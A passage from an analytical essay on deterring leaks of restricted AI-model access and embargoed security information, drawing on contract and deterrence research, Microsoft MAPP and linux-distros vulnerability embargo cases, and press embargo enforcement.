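A fixed sum for each leak could backfire if people treated it as the price of leaking. The legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan has studied a version of this problem. Economists call a breach efficient if the party that breaks the contract gains enough to compensate the other side in full and still be better off. Many people nevertheless feel that breaking a promise is wrong, even if they compensate the other side.

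Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, found that people were more willing to break a contract for profit when the contract itself set the damages. She argues that a written sum clarifies what the parties expect of each other, so someone who breaks the contract and pays can feel they have respected the deal. General contract law also requires payment for a breach, but it doesn't seem to give people the same sense of permission. Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner (2017), in *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, warn that weakening people's moral concerns in this way has an important downside, even if it makes some contracts more efficient.

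People vary widely in how much money it takes to make them break a promise. In *Incentives to Breach*, Wilkinson-Ryan had participants make a deal with an anonymous partner, then offered them increasing amounts to break it. About 19% would break it for any profit, however small. In *Demand for Breach*, the draft of the same research, 27.9% refused even the highest payout, and the rest would break the deal for some amount in between. If vetted users vary this much, a contract designed for the average person will be unnecessary for some of them and won't deter others. But the payouts and the harm to the partner are small in a laboratory, so these percentages don't carry over to leaking an exploit.

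The most famous evidence that penalties can backfire comes from Israeli daycare centers. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private centers in Haifa whose staff had to stay when parents arrived late. Six centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. Late pickups roughly doubled after the fine began, and they remained more frequent after it ended, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the paper.

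Parents may have stopped feeling guilty because they were now paying for the extra time. They may also have inferred from the $3 fine that nothing worse would happen. Before the fine, they didn't know what the center would do if they were often late, and perhaps feared losing their place. The second explanation would apply to a developer too. If a contract sets a $10,000 penalty for revealing that a company belongs to the program, the company may conclude that the developer doesn't care much, and decide that the publicity is worth $10,000.

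The study involved ten centers and a very small fine, so it doesn't show that fines generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, noted that the original data were only weekly averages for each center, so they can't show whether a few parents became much later or many became slightly later. Other field evidence points the other way. Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior*, found that video-store customers who had just paid a late fee were more likely to return their next rentals on time. Large fees worked better than small ones, although the effect faded quickly.

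An engineer with $80,000 is unlikely to see a $1 million charge as a reasonable price for leaking, but a large company that could earn more than that from the leak might. A contract can discourage this view by stating that payment doesn't buy permission and by allowing exclusion as well as the charge. Nobody appears to have tested whether such wording changes how people feel about a breach, but exclusion at least stops a leaker from paying and carrying on as before.

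### Getting caught and getting punished

Research on crime mostly finds that a higher chance of punishment deters people more than a harsher punishment does. The expected-sanction formula doesn't capture this difference, because doubling the penalty has the same effect in it as doubling the chance of having to pay. A 10% chance of losing $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 both cost $1,000 on average, and someone who dislikes risk should, if anything, find the second more frightening.

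The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. For example, putting more police in high-crime areas tends to reduce crime, while making long prison sentences longer deters little additional crime. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2017), Lee and McCrary studied young people in Florida around their eighteenth birthdays, when courts begin to punish them as adults. The likely sentence rises sharply on that day, but offending fell by only about 2%.

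There are several plausible reasons for this. People who expect to get away with something have little reason to think about the penalty. The last years of a long prison sentence are far in the future, and the last $900,000 of a $1 million award is more than most engineers could pay, so neither may add much deterrence. People who are caught also face consequences outside court, such as shame and the loss of a job, and these may be much the same whether the official penalty is large or small.

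Harsher penalties still have some effect. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, estimated that California's threat of 25 years to life for a third serious offense reduced felony arrests among people with two such convictions by 17–20%. The evidence for making punishment more certain is also mixed. Hawaii's HOPE program gave people on probation a short, immediate jail stay for each violation. In a randomized trial, 21% of participants were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of the control group, but a later trial in four other states found no comparable benefit.

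Nagin's conclusion is about the chance of getting caught, not the chance of being convicted once caught. A developer's equivalent of more police would be better logs, individual logins and quick detection. Hiring more aggressive lawyers would raise the chance of a lawsuit after somebody has traced a leak, and there is much less evidence that this kind of risk deters people.

Studies of employees and computer security are less consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that sanctions reduce violations of security rules overall. Sanctions predicted behavior better when the violation was malicious rather than careless, and in cultures where people accept hierarchy and dislike uncertainty.

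Individual studies disagree about whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters people more. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (*User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, 2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies and found that the perceived severity of punishment reduced their intention to misuse systems more than its perceived certainty did. Herath and Rao (*Encouraging Information Security Behaviors in Organizations*, 2009) studied 312 employees at 77 organizations and found that those who thought detection likely were more willing to follow security rules, while those who expected harsher punishment were less willing. The conclusion from research on crime may therefore not hold in offices.

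Most of this research relies on questionnaires. For instance, an employee reads about someone who copies a confidential file and says how likely they would be to do the same. Respondents can say they would behave well without having to do it, and they may not trust the survey to stay anonymous. Trang and Brendel found no meaningful difference between studies that used such scenarios and studies that asked about specific behavior, but people's reports of their own behavior can also be wrong.

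Newer experiments that observe behavior show how much it can differ from what people intend. *Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap* (Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker, 2021) found that people who intended to follow a security policy were less likely to follow it when doing so took a lot of effort. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization over eight months. Training barely changed how many people clicked on the fraudulent links. The experiment didn't test penalties, but it suggests that telling people to be careful isn't enough to change what they do.

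### Four kinds of leaker

Nobody has tested which contract terms work on which leakers of restricted AI access. What follows is inference from the studies above and from known leaks.

A **careless** leaker pastes an API key into a public file or falls for a phishing message. A penalty can only encourage precautions beforehand, so the useful terms require the organization to give access to few people, use individual logins and report a lost key at once. A promise of leniency for prompt reports would help, because a frightened employee may otherwise delay reporting. Since people barely read contracts and skip security steps that take effort, a short warning on the screen where a user creates a key would probably help more than another page of terms. Preventing the key from working outside the company's network would be better still.

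A **boastful** leaker wants to impress friends or strangers. The Mythos group seems to fit this description best. The gain from boasting is modest, so a modest sanction could outweigh it if the leaker thought it likely. Personal logins, a clear notice that the developer monitors use, and the prospect of losing access should therefore deter such a leaker more than a large damages clause. The group reportedly tried to avoid notice, but this is only weak evidence that such measures deter, since its members kept using the model.

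The threat of a severe penalty can do little to stop someone who leaks to friends, as the case of Jack Teixeira shows. Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified US documents with online friends on Discord in 2022 and 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and told him to stop, but he kept his access. Revoking it then would probably have prevented much of the leak.

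A **principled** leaker believes that the public, or somebody in danger, ought to know. The studies of Glassdoor reviews and news articles suggest that NDAs silence some of these people, but the Sora artists went public anyway. A harsh clause is therefore likely to stop an employee with a moderate concern but not one who is sure. The best terms here are exceptions for reports and warnings, because they let principled people act without publishing everything. These exceptions won't satisfy someone who objects to the program itself.

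A **paid or state-directed** leaker weighs an offer against the risk, and the threat of a civil lawsuit adds little for someone already prepared to risk prison. In the experiment with recruiters, higher pay led to more leaking, and a buyer of exploits can raise its offer more easily than a developer can collect a larger award. Someone working for a foreign government may also plan to leave the country. Terms that limit how much each person can access, and that give the developer logs and a right to inspect them, could reduce what the leaker has to sell. A signed acknowledgment that the material is secret might later help a prosecutor show that the leaker knew it was.

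Leakers don't always fit one category. Chen Li-ming, in the TSMC case, wanted to do well at his new job and wasn't simply selling secrets. An engineer might start by boasting and then get an offer from someone who was impressed. A developer usually can't tell in advance which kind of leaker it will face, so it has reason to spend more on measures that help against several kinds, such as individual logins.

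### Are security professionals different?

Security professionals know more than most workers about how companies trace leaks. This could make them more cautious, because they realize how much logs record, or more confident, because they know how to avoid leaving evidence. A monitoring warning that frightens an accountant might make a penetration tester, whose job is to break into systems with permission, curious about how to get around it.

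Vetted AI users may also misunderstand their contracts less often, particularly at large companies with lawyers to ask. If unenforceable clauses work partly because people misunderstand them, they should have less effect on people who are better informed. But the recruiters in the experiment also worked in a relevant profession, and many of them still skipped the page.

Professional norms could discourage leaks even when nobody sues. Security researchers often practice responsible disclosure without any contract, and someone who publishes a dangerous exploit early may lose the respect of colleagues and future clients. But the same norms favor disclosing flaws eventually, so they would conflict with a confidentiality clause that forbids disclosure forever. They probably support one that follows the usual practice.

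A larger problem is that the studies measure averages, while a developer has to worry about exceptions. An NDA that made most engineers more careful would look effective in a survey of 11,500 people, but one engineer who sold an exploit could still do most of the damage. The studies also cover things many people want to do, such as writing reviews or changing jobs. Few people want to leak a cyberweapon, and those who do are unlikely to resemble the average respondent.

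Developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic could produce better evidence by showing a monthly reminder of the rules to a randomly chosen half of their vetted organizations, then comparing the two halves. Serious leaks would be too rare to compare. With 200 organizations and a 1% chance of a leak at each per year, each half would have about one a year. Shared logins are probably far more common and show up in access logs. An experiment could measure those within a few months, although the results would apply mostly to careless users and very little to spies.

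## What happened when vulnerability embargoes were broken?

Software companies have shared dangerous secrets with outsiders for much longer than AI developers have. When someone finds a serious flaw, the software's maker often tells selected companies before the public, so that they can have protection ready when the news comes out. These companies accept an embargo, which is an agreement to keep the information private until a set time. Like vetted AI users, they hold something that attackers would pay for.

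Microsoft requires its security partners to sign an NDA, while the linux-distros mailing list, through which the makers of Linux systems learn about flaws, relies on membership rules. Embargoes on the list have ended early, and Microsoft has had one confirmed breach and two suspected ones. In the confirmed case, Microsoft removed the partner from its program.

### Hangzhou DPTech, 2012

Microsoft releases most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Attackers then study the patches to work out which flaws Microsoft fixed. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, Microsoft tells security vendors about the flaws beforehand so that their products can block attacks from the first day.

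On March 13, 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within three days, code that used the flaw to crash Windows machines was circulating on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who discovered the flaw, recognized a data packet he had written for his own report. The code also contained what looked like a Microsoft case number. Microsoft acknowledged that the code appeared to match information it had given to MAPP partners.

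About seven weeks later, Microsoft named the source. Wee announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese maker of network security products, had breached its NDA and that Microsoft had removed it from the program. Wee didn't explain how Microsoft traced the leak or whether DPTech had leaked on purpose, and mentioned no lawsuit or damages. Microsoft may have made a private claim, but the only penalty other partners could see was DPTech's removal.

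This leak was unusually easy to investigate because the code contained traces of its origin. It was also less harmful than it could have been, because the patch was already out when the code appeared in public, and the code crashed computers without taking control of them. Microsoft would probably have had trouble proving a large loss of its own, as OpenAI would in the earlier example of the leaked exploit.

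### Two suspected leaks

Nobody has publicly established that a MAPP partner caused either of the next two incidents. In January 2021, hackers were already using previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. On February 23, Microsoft gave security partners details that included proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works. A much larger wave of attacks began around February 28, and Microsoft released its patches on March 2, a week earlier than planned.

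Some of the tools in the second wave reportedly resembled the code that Microsoft had distributed, which is a reason to suspect a partner leaked it. But the January attackers had a working exploit before the partners received theirs, and they could have passed it on. Microsoft investigated and hasn't publicly named a partner as the source.

The 2025 case involved SharePoint, which organizations use to share documents. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said that MAPP members received notices about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Attacks began as early as July 7, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025). Microsoft released incomplete first patches on July 8 and the final ones on July 21. By then, groups based in China had hijacked more than 400 servers, according to Paganini's *After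 SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the notices to write the exploits. The timing supports this less than it seems to. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in Berlin on May 16, so it was already public knowledge that SharePoint had a serious hole. The first patches came 53 days after the contest, and partners had notice for the last 14 of those days. If the attacks had started on a random day in that period, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of their falling within the notice window.

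Childs also pointed out that the attackers had an exploit that got around the July 8 patches. This would suggest inside knowledge if they had it before the patches came out, but Microsoft linked the July 7 attempts to the original flaws, and attackers could have developed the workaround later by studying the incomplete patches. A leak could also have come from outside MAPP, since Microsoft had engineers in China maintaining SharePoint. No public evidence about SharePoint is as specific as that in the Remote Desktop case, where investigators could compare the leaked code with what Microsoft had sent out.

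Microsoft changed the program anyway, limiting access in July for partners in countries with mandatory disclosure laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Paganini reports that those partners would now get a general written description of each flaw but no proof-of-concept code. Microsoft's spokesperson said the company suspends or removes partners that violate their contract, but did not say that it had removed any over SharePoint.

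Like OpenAI's suspension of all the Sora artists, this measure applied to a whole group, so Microsoft didn't need to know which partner had leaked, or whether any had. It also hurt partners that had complied with their agreements, and those partners' customers.

### Six hours' notice

MAPP partners used to receive their first notice two weeks before Patch Tuesday, as Childs described in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. The program now has four tiers, and Microsoft gives most partners much less time:

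| Tier | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Who can belong |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners under a mandatory disclosure law, who get no proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners without such an obligation |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners who share data on threats and have no such obligation |
| Validate | By invitation; Microsoft states no fixed period | A few highly trusted partners who test Microsoft's guidance |

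A mandatory disclosure law, such as China's 48-hour rule, can force even an honest partner to pass information on. Applicants must therefore tell Microsoft about any duty to report vulnerabilities to a third party. Microsoft says in one part of its program description that all newcomers start in Entry, but in another that those without a disclosure obligation start in Entry+.

Shorter notice before a patch makes a leak less useful to an attacker. Suppose an attacker needs two days to turn a leaked notice into a working exploit. With two weeks' notice, the attacker would have 12 days to use the exploit before a patch existed. Five days' notice would leave three days, and 24 hours or less would leave none. After Patch Tuesday, the attacker can study the patch itself, so the leaked notice adds little. Writing the exploit takes longer if the notice omits proof-of-concept code, but less time with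 a capable AI model. If it takes three hours, even six hours' notice leaves the attacker three hours to use the exploit before the patch.

But honest partners also have only six hours to write a protection and test it. A rushed protection might miss attacks or block legitimate traffic. Companies that buy security products from a Chinese vendor may be less well protected on Patch Tuesday, even if the vendor has never leaked anything.

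Microsoft still requires partners to sign an NDA. They must also sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, show that they can protect its data, and send reports 10 and 30 days after each release. Companies that make penetration-testing tools or exploit frameworks can't join. Microsoft may suspend or expel partners who fall below the program's minimum requirements. The NDA covers the program's operations and data, so partners may advertise their membership. Anthropic adopted a similar approach when it loosened the Glasswing terms.

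### A mailing list with rules

Openwall, a project that develops security software, runs the linux-distros mailing list. A researcher who finds a flaw in Linux can use the list to tell the makers of many distributions (packaged versions of Linux) at once. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the list's rules. In 2025, Openwall listed 21 member organizations or teams, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon and a team from Microsoft.

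The list accepts embargoes of up to 14 days and prefers less than seven. Members may share a report only with colleagues who need it to fix the flaw and have agreed to the same terms. Members may not hint at the flaw to anyone else, so they can't protect their own customers early with an unexplained update. A member that leaks must urgently tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, then investigate and explain what it will do to prevent another leak.

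The rules don't include fines, damages or expulsion. Openwall relies more on choosing members carefully. An applicant needs a record of at least a year of fixing security flaws quickly. Someone who is already on the list, or who has been active on Openwall's public security list for years, must also vouch for one of the applicant's people. Openwall discusses applications in public.

An NDA would be hard to use in this community. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that the security team for the kernel, the core of the operating system, "is not a formal body" and so can't enter into one. Openwall's members do have to accept its rules, which a court might treat as a contract. But a volunteer project that sued over a leak would have difficulty showing what it had lost.

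Rules without penalties still need someone willing to enforce them. In early 2022, a person who had already reported a flaw to the linux-distros list planned to ignore its policy, and a member from a major distribution objected. Afterward, people "felt discouraged from enforcing the policy", according to *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel* by Openwall's founder, who goes by Solar Designer (2022).

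### Embargoes that ended early

For each report, Openwall publishes the report date, the planned disclosure date, and the date the details appeared on its public list, oss-security. This is much better data than any AI developer has released. Openwall (2026) counts 139 reports from January through October 2026, all under embargo. The median embargo lasted 6.73 days.

Five of the 139, or 3.6%, ended about a day or more before the original planned date:

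| Flaw | Reported to the list | Planned disclosure | Actual disclosure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Frag, in the Linux kernel | May 7 | May 12 | May 7, after four hours | An outsider published an exploit for part of it |
| A logic bug in the Linux kernel | May 14 | May 20 | May 15, after about three and a half hours | Openwall's table gives none |
| uutils coreutils, a set of basic commands | August 19 | August 26 | August 20 | The flaw was already public |
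| PHP, a programming language for websites | October 19 | October 22 | October 21 | Openwall's table gives none |
| A compromise at eMudhra, which issues website certificates | October 19 | November 2 | October 20 | Openwall's table gives none |

None of the five entries records a leak by a list member. An embargo can also end early because a patch is ready or somebody notices attacks. Even if members leaked in all three unexplained cases, the rate would be 3 in 139.

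The 139 embargoes lasted 8.62 days on average, or about 1,200 days in total, so roughly one ended early for every 240 days of secrecy. If that rate held constant, a 14-day embargo would have about a 6% chance of ending early and a 90-day embargo about a 31% chance. The list's short limit on embargo length may therefore matter as much as its choice of members.

This estimate is crude, partly because five events are too few for a precise rate. The average also includes some odd cases. The longest embargo of the year, nearly 58 days, was for a report labeled "AI slop" in its public posting, and several other embargoes ran past their planned dates.

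The larger problem is that this record, like the list of known AI leaks, omits leaks that stayed secret. If an employee of a distribution sold a report to an intelligence agency, the embargo would still end on schedule. Openwall assigns members to watch public mailing lists and code repositories for leaks (Amazon checks first, with SUSE as backup), which can catch a careless post but not a private sale.

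### Dirty Frag

In late April 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately told Linux maintainers about two flaws that he called Dirty Frag. Together, the flaws let anyone with an ordinary account on most Linux systems take full control of the machine. Another team had published a similar flaw, Copy Fail, on April 29, and its work had inspired Kim to look for more.

Kim also sent patches to the kernel's networking list. On May 7 he gave linux-distros the full details and his exploit under a five-day embargo. The forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* (2026) quotes his timeline, which includes an agreement that he would publish if a third party published the exploit first. An outsider published it the same day. With the distributions' agreement, Kim then released everything, less than four hours after his message to linux-distros.

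Early accounts disagreed about the outsider. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reported that nobody knew who it was. Tom's Hardware guessed that criminals already had the exploit, and a participant in the forum thread suspected a leak by someone in a hacking group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) said the embargo was broken but named no one.

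iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* found the person, a developer named Trevor who also goes by _SiCK. Trevor had seen the fix for one of the flaws in the kernel's public code and worked backward from it to an exploit. Another researcher had already remarked in public that the fix looked like Copy Fail. Trevor had no contact with the list and didn't know about the May 12 date. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," Trevor told iTnews.

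Trevor would have a reason to deny receiving a leak, but the other evidence supports the denial. Kim had sent the list details of both flaws, but the outsider published only one, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). The outsider could have learned about that flaw from its public fix. Someone copying from Kim's message would probably have published the complete attack. The fix became public around May 7, which could explain why Kim's message and the outsider's publication both came that day.

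An NDA signed by every member of linux-distros would have made no difference, because Trevor had made no promise of secrecy and anyone could read the published fix. A contract claim against Trevor would have had zero chance of success, so the size of the award would not have mattered in the expected-sanction formula.

The distributions knew about this weakness. Openwall's rules generally treat a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository. They allow occasional exceptions, including for some kernel flaws, if the change doesn't look like a security fix. These exceptions assume that nobody will notice what the change fixes. That assumption failed here because Copy Fail had just drawn attention to this kind of flaw.

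The early disclosure did some harm. One of the two flaws still had no patch in the kernel, and Kim's release told attackers about it. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and mitigations by May 8, while several other distributions were still working on theirs. Microsoft saw a small number of attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. Kim and the distributions might have limited the damage by publishing only what Trevor had already revealed. But attackers were about to search the same code for related flaws, and administrators needed to know which parts were affected so they could protect their machines by switching them off.

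### When others can find the same flaw

Trevor used no AI, but AI makes this kind of independent discovery more common. On April 28, just before Dirty Frag, the engineer Jeremy Stanley asked other maintainers whether embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model. Coopersmith (2026) replied under the same title that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used internet name servers seemed to agree.

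The Linux kernel project has since made it a rule that anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public", because its security team has seen several researchers report the same bug, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", as Tom's Hardware reported. The project still tells people not to publish code that triggers the bug, but maintainers can ask for it privately.

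Stanley also worried that AI companies would train their models on embargoed reports and so reveal the flaws to other users. The developer Greg Dahlman replied that training a new model takes much longer than the embargoes, which last at most 14 days. He thought the real problem was that AI had made flaws easy to find without making them as easy to patch. Shorter embargoes wouldn't fix that, and dropping them would leave defenders with even less time.

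Openwall's figures don't show embargoes breaking down. Openwall (2025) recorded 44 reports in the first seven months of 2025, with a median embargo of 7.01 days. There were 91 reports in the same months of 2026, and the median for the year through October was only slightly lower than in 2025. Five of 139 embargoes ended early, fewer than would be expected if outsiders were constantly publishing the same flaws.

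This is only partly reassuring. People who find the same flaw often report it privately, so the maintainers receive duplicates but nothing is disclosed early. Criminals have no reason to publish. If researchers follow the kernel's new rule, the flaws that others are most likely to find will no longer reach the private list.

Independent discovery limits what an NDA can achieve even if everybody obeys it. Suppose that outsiders discover a flaw at a rate of *r* per day and that the people who know about it leak it at a rate of *l* per day. If both rates are constant, the secret lasts 1/(*r* + *l*) days on average. Say that recipients would leak after 100 days on average without an NDA and after 1,000 days with one. (These numbers are invented.) The benefit of the NDA then depends on how long outsiders need:

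| Average time until an outsider finds the flaw | Secret lasts without an NDA | Secret lasts with an NDA | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 91 days | 500 days | 409 days |
| 100 days | 50 days | 91 days | 41 days |
| 10 days | 9.1 days | 9.9 days | 0.8 days |

In every row of the table, the NDA makes recipients ten times less likely to leak on a given day. When outsiders need only ten days to find the flaw themselves, the NDA delays disclosure by less than a day. A lawsuit over such a leak would also be expensive, and causation would be hard to prove because the leaker could argue that the flaw was about to come out anyway.

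A flaw found with a restricted model may stay secret longer than one found with a public model, because fewer people can use the restricted model. But about 200 organizations have access to Anthropic's restricted models through Glasswing, and many of them examine the same popular software. Other developers are also catching up. Anthropic expected its lead to last 6 to 12 months, and the six-month mark passed in October.

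Independent discovery matters much less for leaks of access. Outsiders can find the same software flaw by reading the code, but they can't work out an employee's password that way. An NDA covering a login stays useful as long as the model behind it is better than what outsiders can already use. A developer's contracts could therefore set short periods of secrecy for flaws and protect credentials until they expire. Openwall already has a similar policy for exploits, which lets a reporter hold one back for up to 30 days after describing the flaw and suggests basing the delay on how long others would need to write their own.

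### Exclusion among security firms

Expulsion can be a serious sanction for a security firm that depends on early information. Suppose early notice is worth $100,000 a year to a vendor that expects to stay in MAPP for ten years. Expulsion would cost it $1 million, ignoring interest. If there is a 30% chance that Microsoft traces a leak and expels the vendor, the expected cost is $300,000, about seven times the $42,000 expected sanction from the million-dollar lawsuit in the earlier example.

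Microsoft's new tiers may weaken the threat of expulsion for some partners. If six hours' notice is worth only $10,000 a year, the expected cost of expulsion drops to $30,000. Partners in the lowest tier have less to lose by leaking, although they also have less information to leak. The threat is weaker still if the leaker works for a government that would compensate the company, or if an employee leaks without caring whether the company stays in the program.

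Openwall can remove someone from the linux-distros list with very little procedure. In 2019 it dropped two independent volunteers after telling them by private email (Solar Designer, 2019, *independent volunteers on distros list*). They had been inactive and were not accused of leaking anything. Removing a major distribution such as Amazon's would be much harder to justify, because its users would wait longer for patches even though they didn't choose who reads its security mail. An AI developer faces the same difficulty if it excludes a hospital or a maintainer of widely used software.

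Comparing MAPP with linux-distros can't show how much difference an NDA makes, because the two differ in too many other ways. MAPP's partners sell security products, and some work under disclosure laws that conflict with secrecy. The members of linux-distros need the information to repair their own systems. Microsoft's response to the SharePoint attacks is more informative. Although Microsoft has an NDA and plenty of lawyers, it responded by giving some partners less information, which it could do without winning a case or identifying a leaker.

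A milder form of exclusion is to notify someone later. In July 2017 the Belgian researcher Mathy Vanhoef warned OpenBSD, a free operating system, about KRACK, a set of attacks on the encryption that protects Wi-Fi. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, complained about having to withhold a finished patch, so Vanhoef let the project release it quietly. It did so at the end of August, about seven weeks before the public announcement on October 16.

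OpenBSD had permission to do this, though many people later described it as a broken embargo. Vanhoef regretted giving permission because anyone who studied the patch could have discovered the attack, as Trevor later did with Dirty Frag. He decided to notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes. That would give the project less time to prepare a patch, but it would also shorten the period in which others could discover the flaw from the patch before the embargo ended.

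## What happened when press and statistical embargoes were broken?

Journalists who break an embargo rarely face a lawsuit. Instead, they lose early access to information, and sometimes their colleagues and competitors lose it too. The source can usually tell who broke the embargo, because the journalist has published a story. Leaks of official statistics are much harder to notice. Someone who learns an inflation figure a day early can trade on it and tell nobody, and economists have found signs of this in market prices without identifying any leakers.

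### Early papers in return for a promise

Scientific journals often let reporters read a paper several days before publication. EurekAlert!, a news service run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), defines an embargo as the date and time when reporters who agreed to wait in exchange for advance access may make the information public. The arrangement gives reporters time to understand the paper and call other scientists, which makes their stories more accurate, and it lets the journal choose the day they all appear.

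*Mind the hack*, a magazine feature by Cartwright on the embargo system, reports that the journal *Science* emailed its upcoming papers to about 5,400 journalists every week. It adds that journalists have no legal obligation to respect an embargo. That may be too strong, since the US Supreme Court has allowed a source to sue newspapers that broke a promise of anonymity. But a journal that sued over a story published a day early would have almost no financial loss to prove.

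Journals therefore rely on reporters wanting early access to future papers. Under PLOS's *Embargo Policy*, the publisher removes individuals who break an embargo from its press list for as long as it sees fit. Other sources punish the whole organization. In 2016 the technology site Motherboard published a story about a *Science* paper before the embargo lifted, and Motherboard and its parent company, Vice, lost access to embargoed material on EurekAlert for six weeks. Motherboard had apologized publicly, but AAAS, which runs EurekAlert, determined that Motherboard reporters had been involved in an earlier violation, according to NASW (2016), an association of science writers.

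EurekAlert was gentler with a first offense that summer. Philipp Hummel, an editor at the German newspaper *Die Welt*, had used the service for six years when he accidentally published a story early. AAAS let him keep his access and monitored him for 90 days. In September, a stranger on Twitter offered him embargoed press releases, and he warned AAAS that somebody had hacked EurekAlert, according to Vence in *Q&A*. He might have warned AAAS even if it had banned him, but he would have had less reason to help.

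Organizations that enforce embargoes disagree about how many of an offender's colleagues to punish. In 2010 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) cut off every reporter and editor at the *Sunday Times* because one of its journalists had published a story a day early. Oliver's *Medical journal bans Sunday Times from reports after embargo break* noted that the same journalist had broken another journal's embargo that month. A year earlier, EurekAlert had banned *The Sun* for six months but spared the other newspapers owned by the same company. British science writers complained that this was inconsistent with earlier bans, some of which had covered whole companies.

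*The Sun* also denied the breach. Its front page had announced that NASA had found methane on Mars, and the reporter, Paul Sutherland, said he had worked the story out from information NASA had already made available. Press Gazette's *Sun denies breaking embargo on Mars gas discovery story* quoted another journalist's objection that a source could strike someone off its list without an appeal or independent hearing. Because the source decides alone, it can also exclude someone who, like the developer who exposed part of Dirty Frag, found the information independently.

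### Does losing access deter journalists?

Embargoes mostly hold. The European Journalism Observatory's *Research journalists still observe news embargoes* describes interviews with journalists, academics and public relations staff in the UK and Europe in autumn 2014. Breaches were rare and usually came from human error, and sources seldom punished them. Journalists respected embargoes mainly because they didn't want their peers to think they had cheated. People who agree to an interview about embargoes may be more conscientious than average, but the small number of known breaches is consistent with their account.

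Nobody seems to publish a count of breaches alongside the number of embargoed releases, as Openwall does for Linux flaws. *Who broke the embargo?*, an opinion piece in Physics Today, says only that breaches happen "several times a year". If that means six, and all six involved the weekly mailing from *Science*, about one mailing in nine would leak (6 ÷ 52). But each mailing goes to 5,400 recipients, so there would be only one breach for every 47,000 or so copies sent. The estimate is crude, since most recipients ignore most papers and some of the six breaches would involve other journals. Even so, it fits the earlier arithmetic for large groups of vetted users.

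Rival news organizations help enforce embargoes. AAAS said it had received many complaints about *The Sun* from news organizations that had waited, and JAMA publicly thanked reporters who notify it of violations. A newspaper notices at once when a competitor publishes early, and it has a commercial reason to complain. Vetted AI users can't monitor one another this way. A bank in Glasswing wouldn't know that another bank's engineer had shared a login, and might lose nothing from it.

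Punishing one newspaper doesn't necessarily deter others. In late 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) suspended the *New York Times* from its media list for two weeks over a story on measles deaths, and notified other journalists of the punishment. Oransky (2007), in *Embargoes, the NY Times, and the WHO*, couldn't recall any organization sending such a notice before. About a week later the WHO had to lift another embargo early, and Oransky (2007), in *WHO media sanctions have little effect*, found that Voice of America and a news site in Tonga had published early. He concluded that the punishment hadn't deterred them. But one week is too short to judge, either story could have been a mistake, and nobody knows how many editors became more careful after reading the notice.

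A sanction of this size can deter a news site from breaking an embargo for a routine story but not for an exceptional one. In an invented example, a site values early access to papers at $20,000 a year, so a six-week ban costs it about $2,300. The expected loss is nearly as large, because the breach would almost certainly be traced to the site. It wouldn't risk that for a routine story, but it might for an exclusive worth $10,000. David Whitehouse, a former science editor of BBC News Online, told Cartwright that he would normally keep an embargo he had agreed to, but not for "a humdinger of a story". He reasoned that a journal that stopped sending papers to the BBC would hurt itself more than the BBC. A large cloud company in an AI access program could likewise reason that excluding it would hurt the program more than the company.

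Journals can also respond to a broken embargo by lifting it for everyone, which requires no sanction. One journal did this after the *Guardian* published early on a study of mantis shrimp larvae, and *Science* did it after an early story about Arctic dogs. Both cases appear in the feed of the blog Embargo Watch, under *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to*. Lifting the embargo removes most of the offender's lead, and learning about these findings a day early harms nobody. Publishing a software flaw early is riskier, as Dirty Frag showed.

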